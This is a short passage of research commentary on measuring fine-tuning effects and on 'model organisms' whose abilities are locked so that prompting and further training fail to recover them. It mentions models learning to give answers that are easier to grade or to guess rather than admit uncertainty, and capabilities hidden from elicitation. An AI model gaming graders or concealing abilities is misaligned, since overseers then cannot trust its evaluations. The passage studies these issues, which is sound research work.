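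Ordinary tuning also changes tone, length, format, willingness to answer and knowledge all at once. Suppose training a warm model on 20 plain, direct answers raises its score by 10 points. The model may have stopped agreeing with mistaken users, started giving short answers that are easier to grade, or learned to guess instead of saying it is unsure. Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing several small training sets that each change one feature, with questions from other subjects as the final test.

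When a method succeeds on an easily unlocked model, the weak lock may also explain the result more than the method's strength does. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers can build models that better resist both prompting and further training, so a failed attempt to recover an ability does not prove that it is gone.
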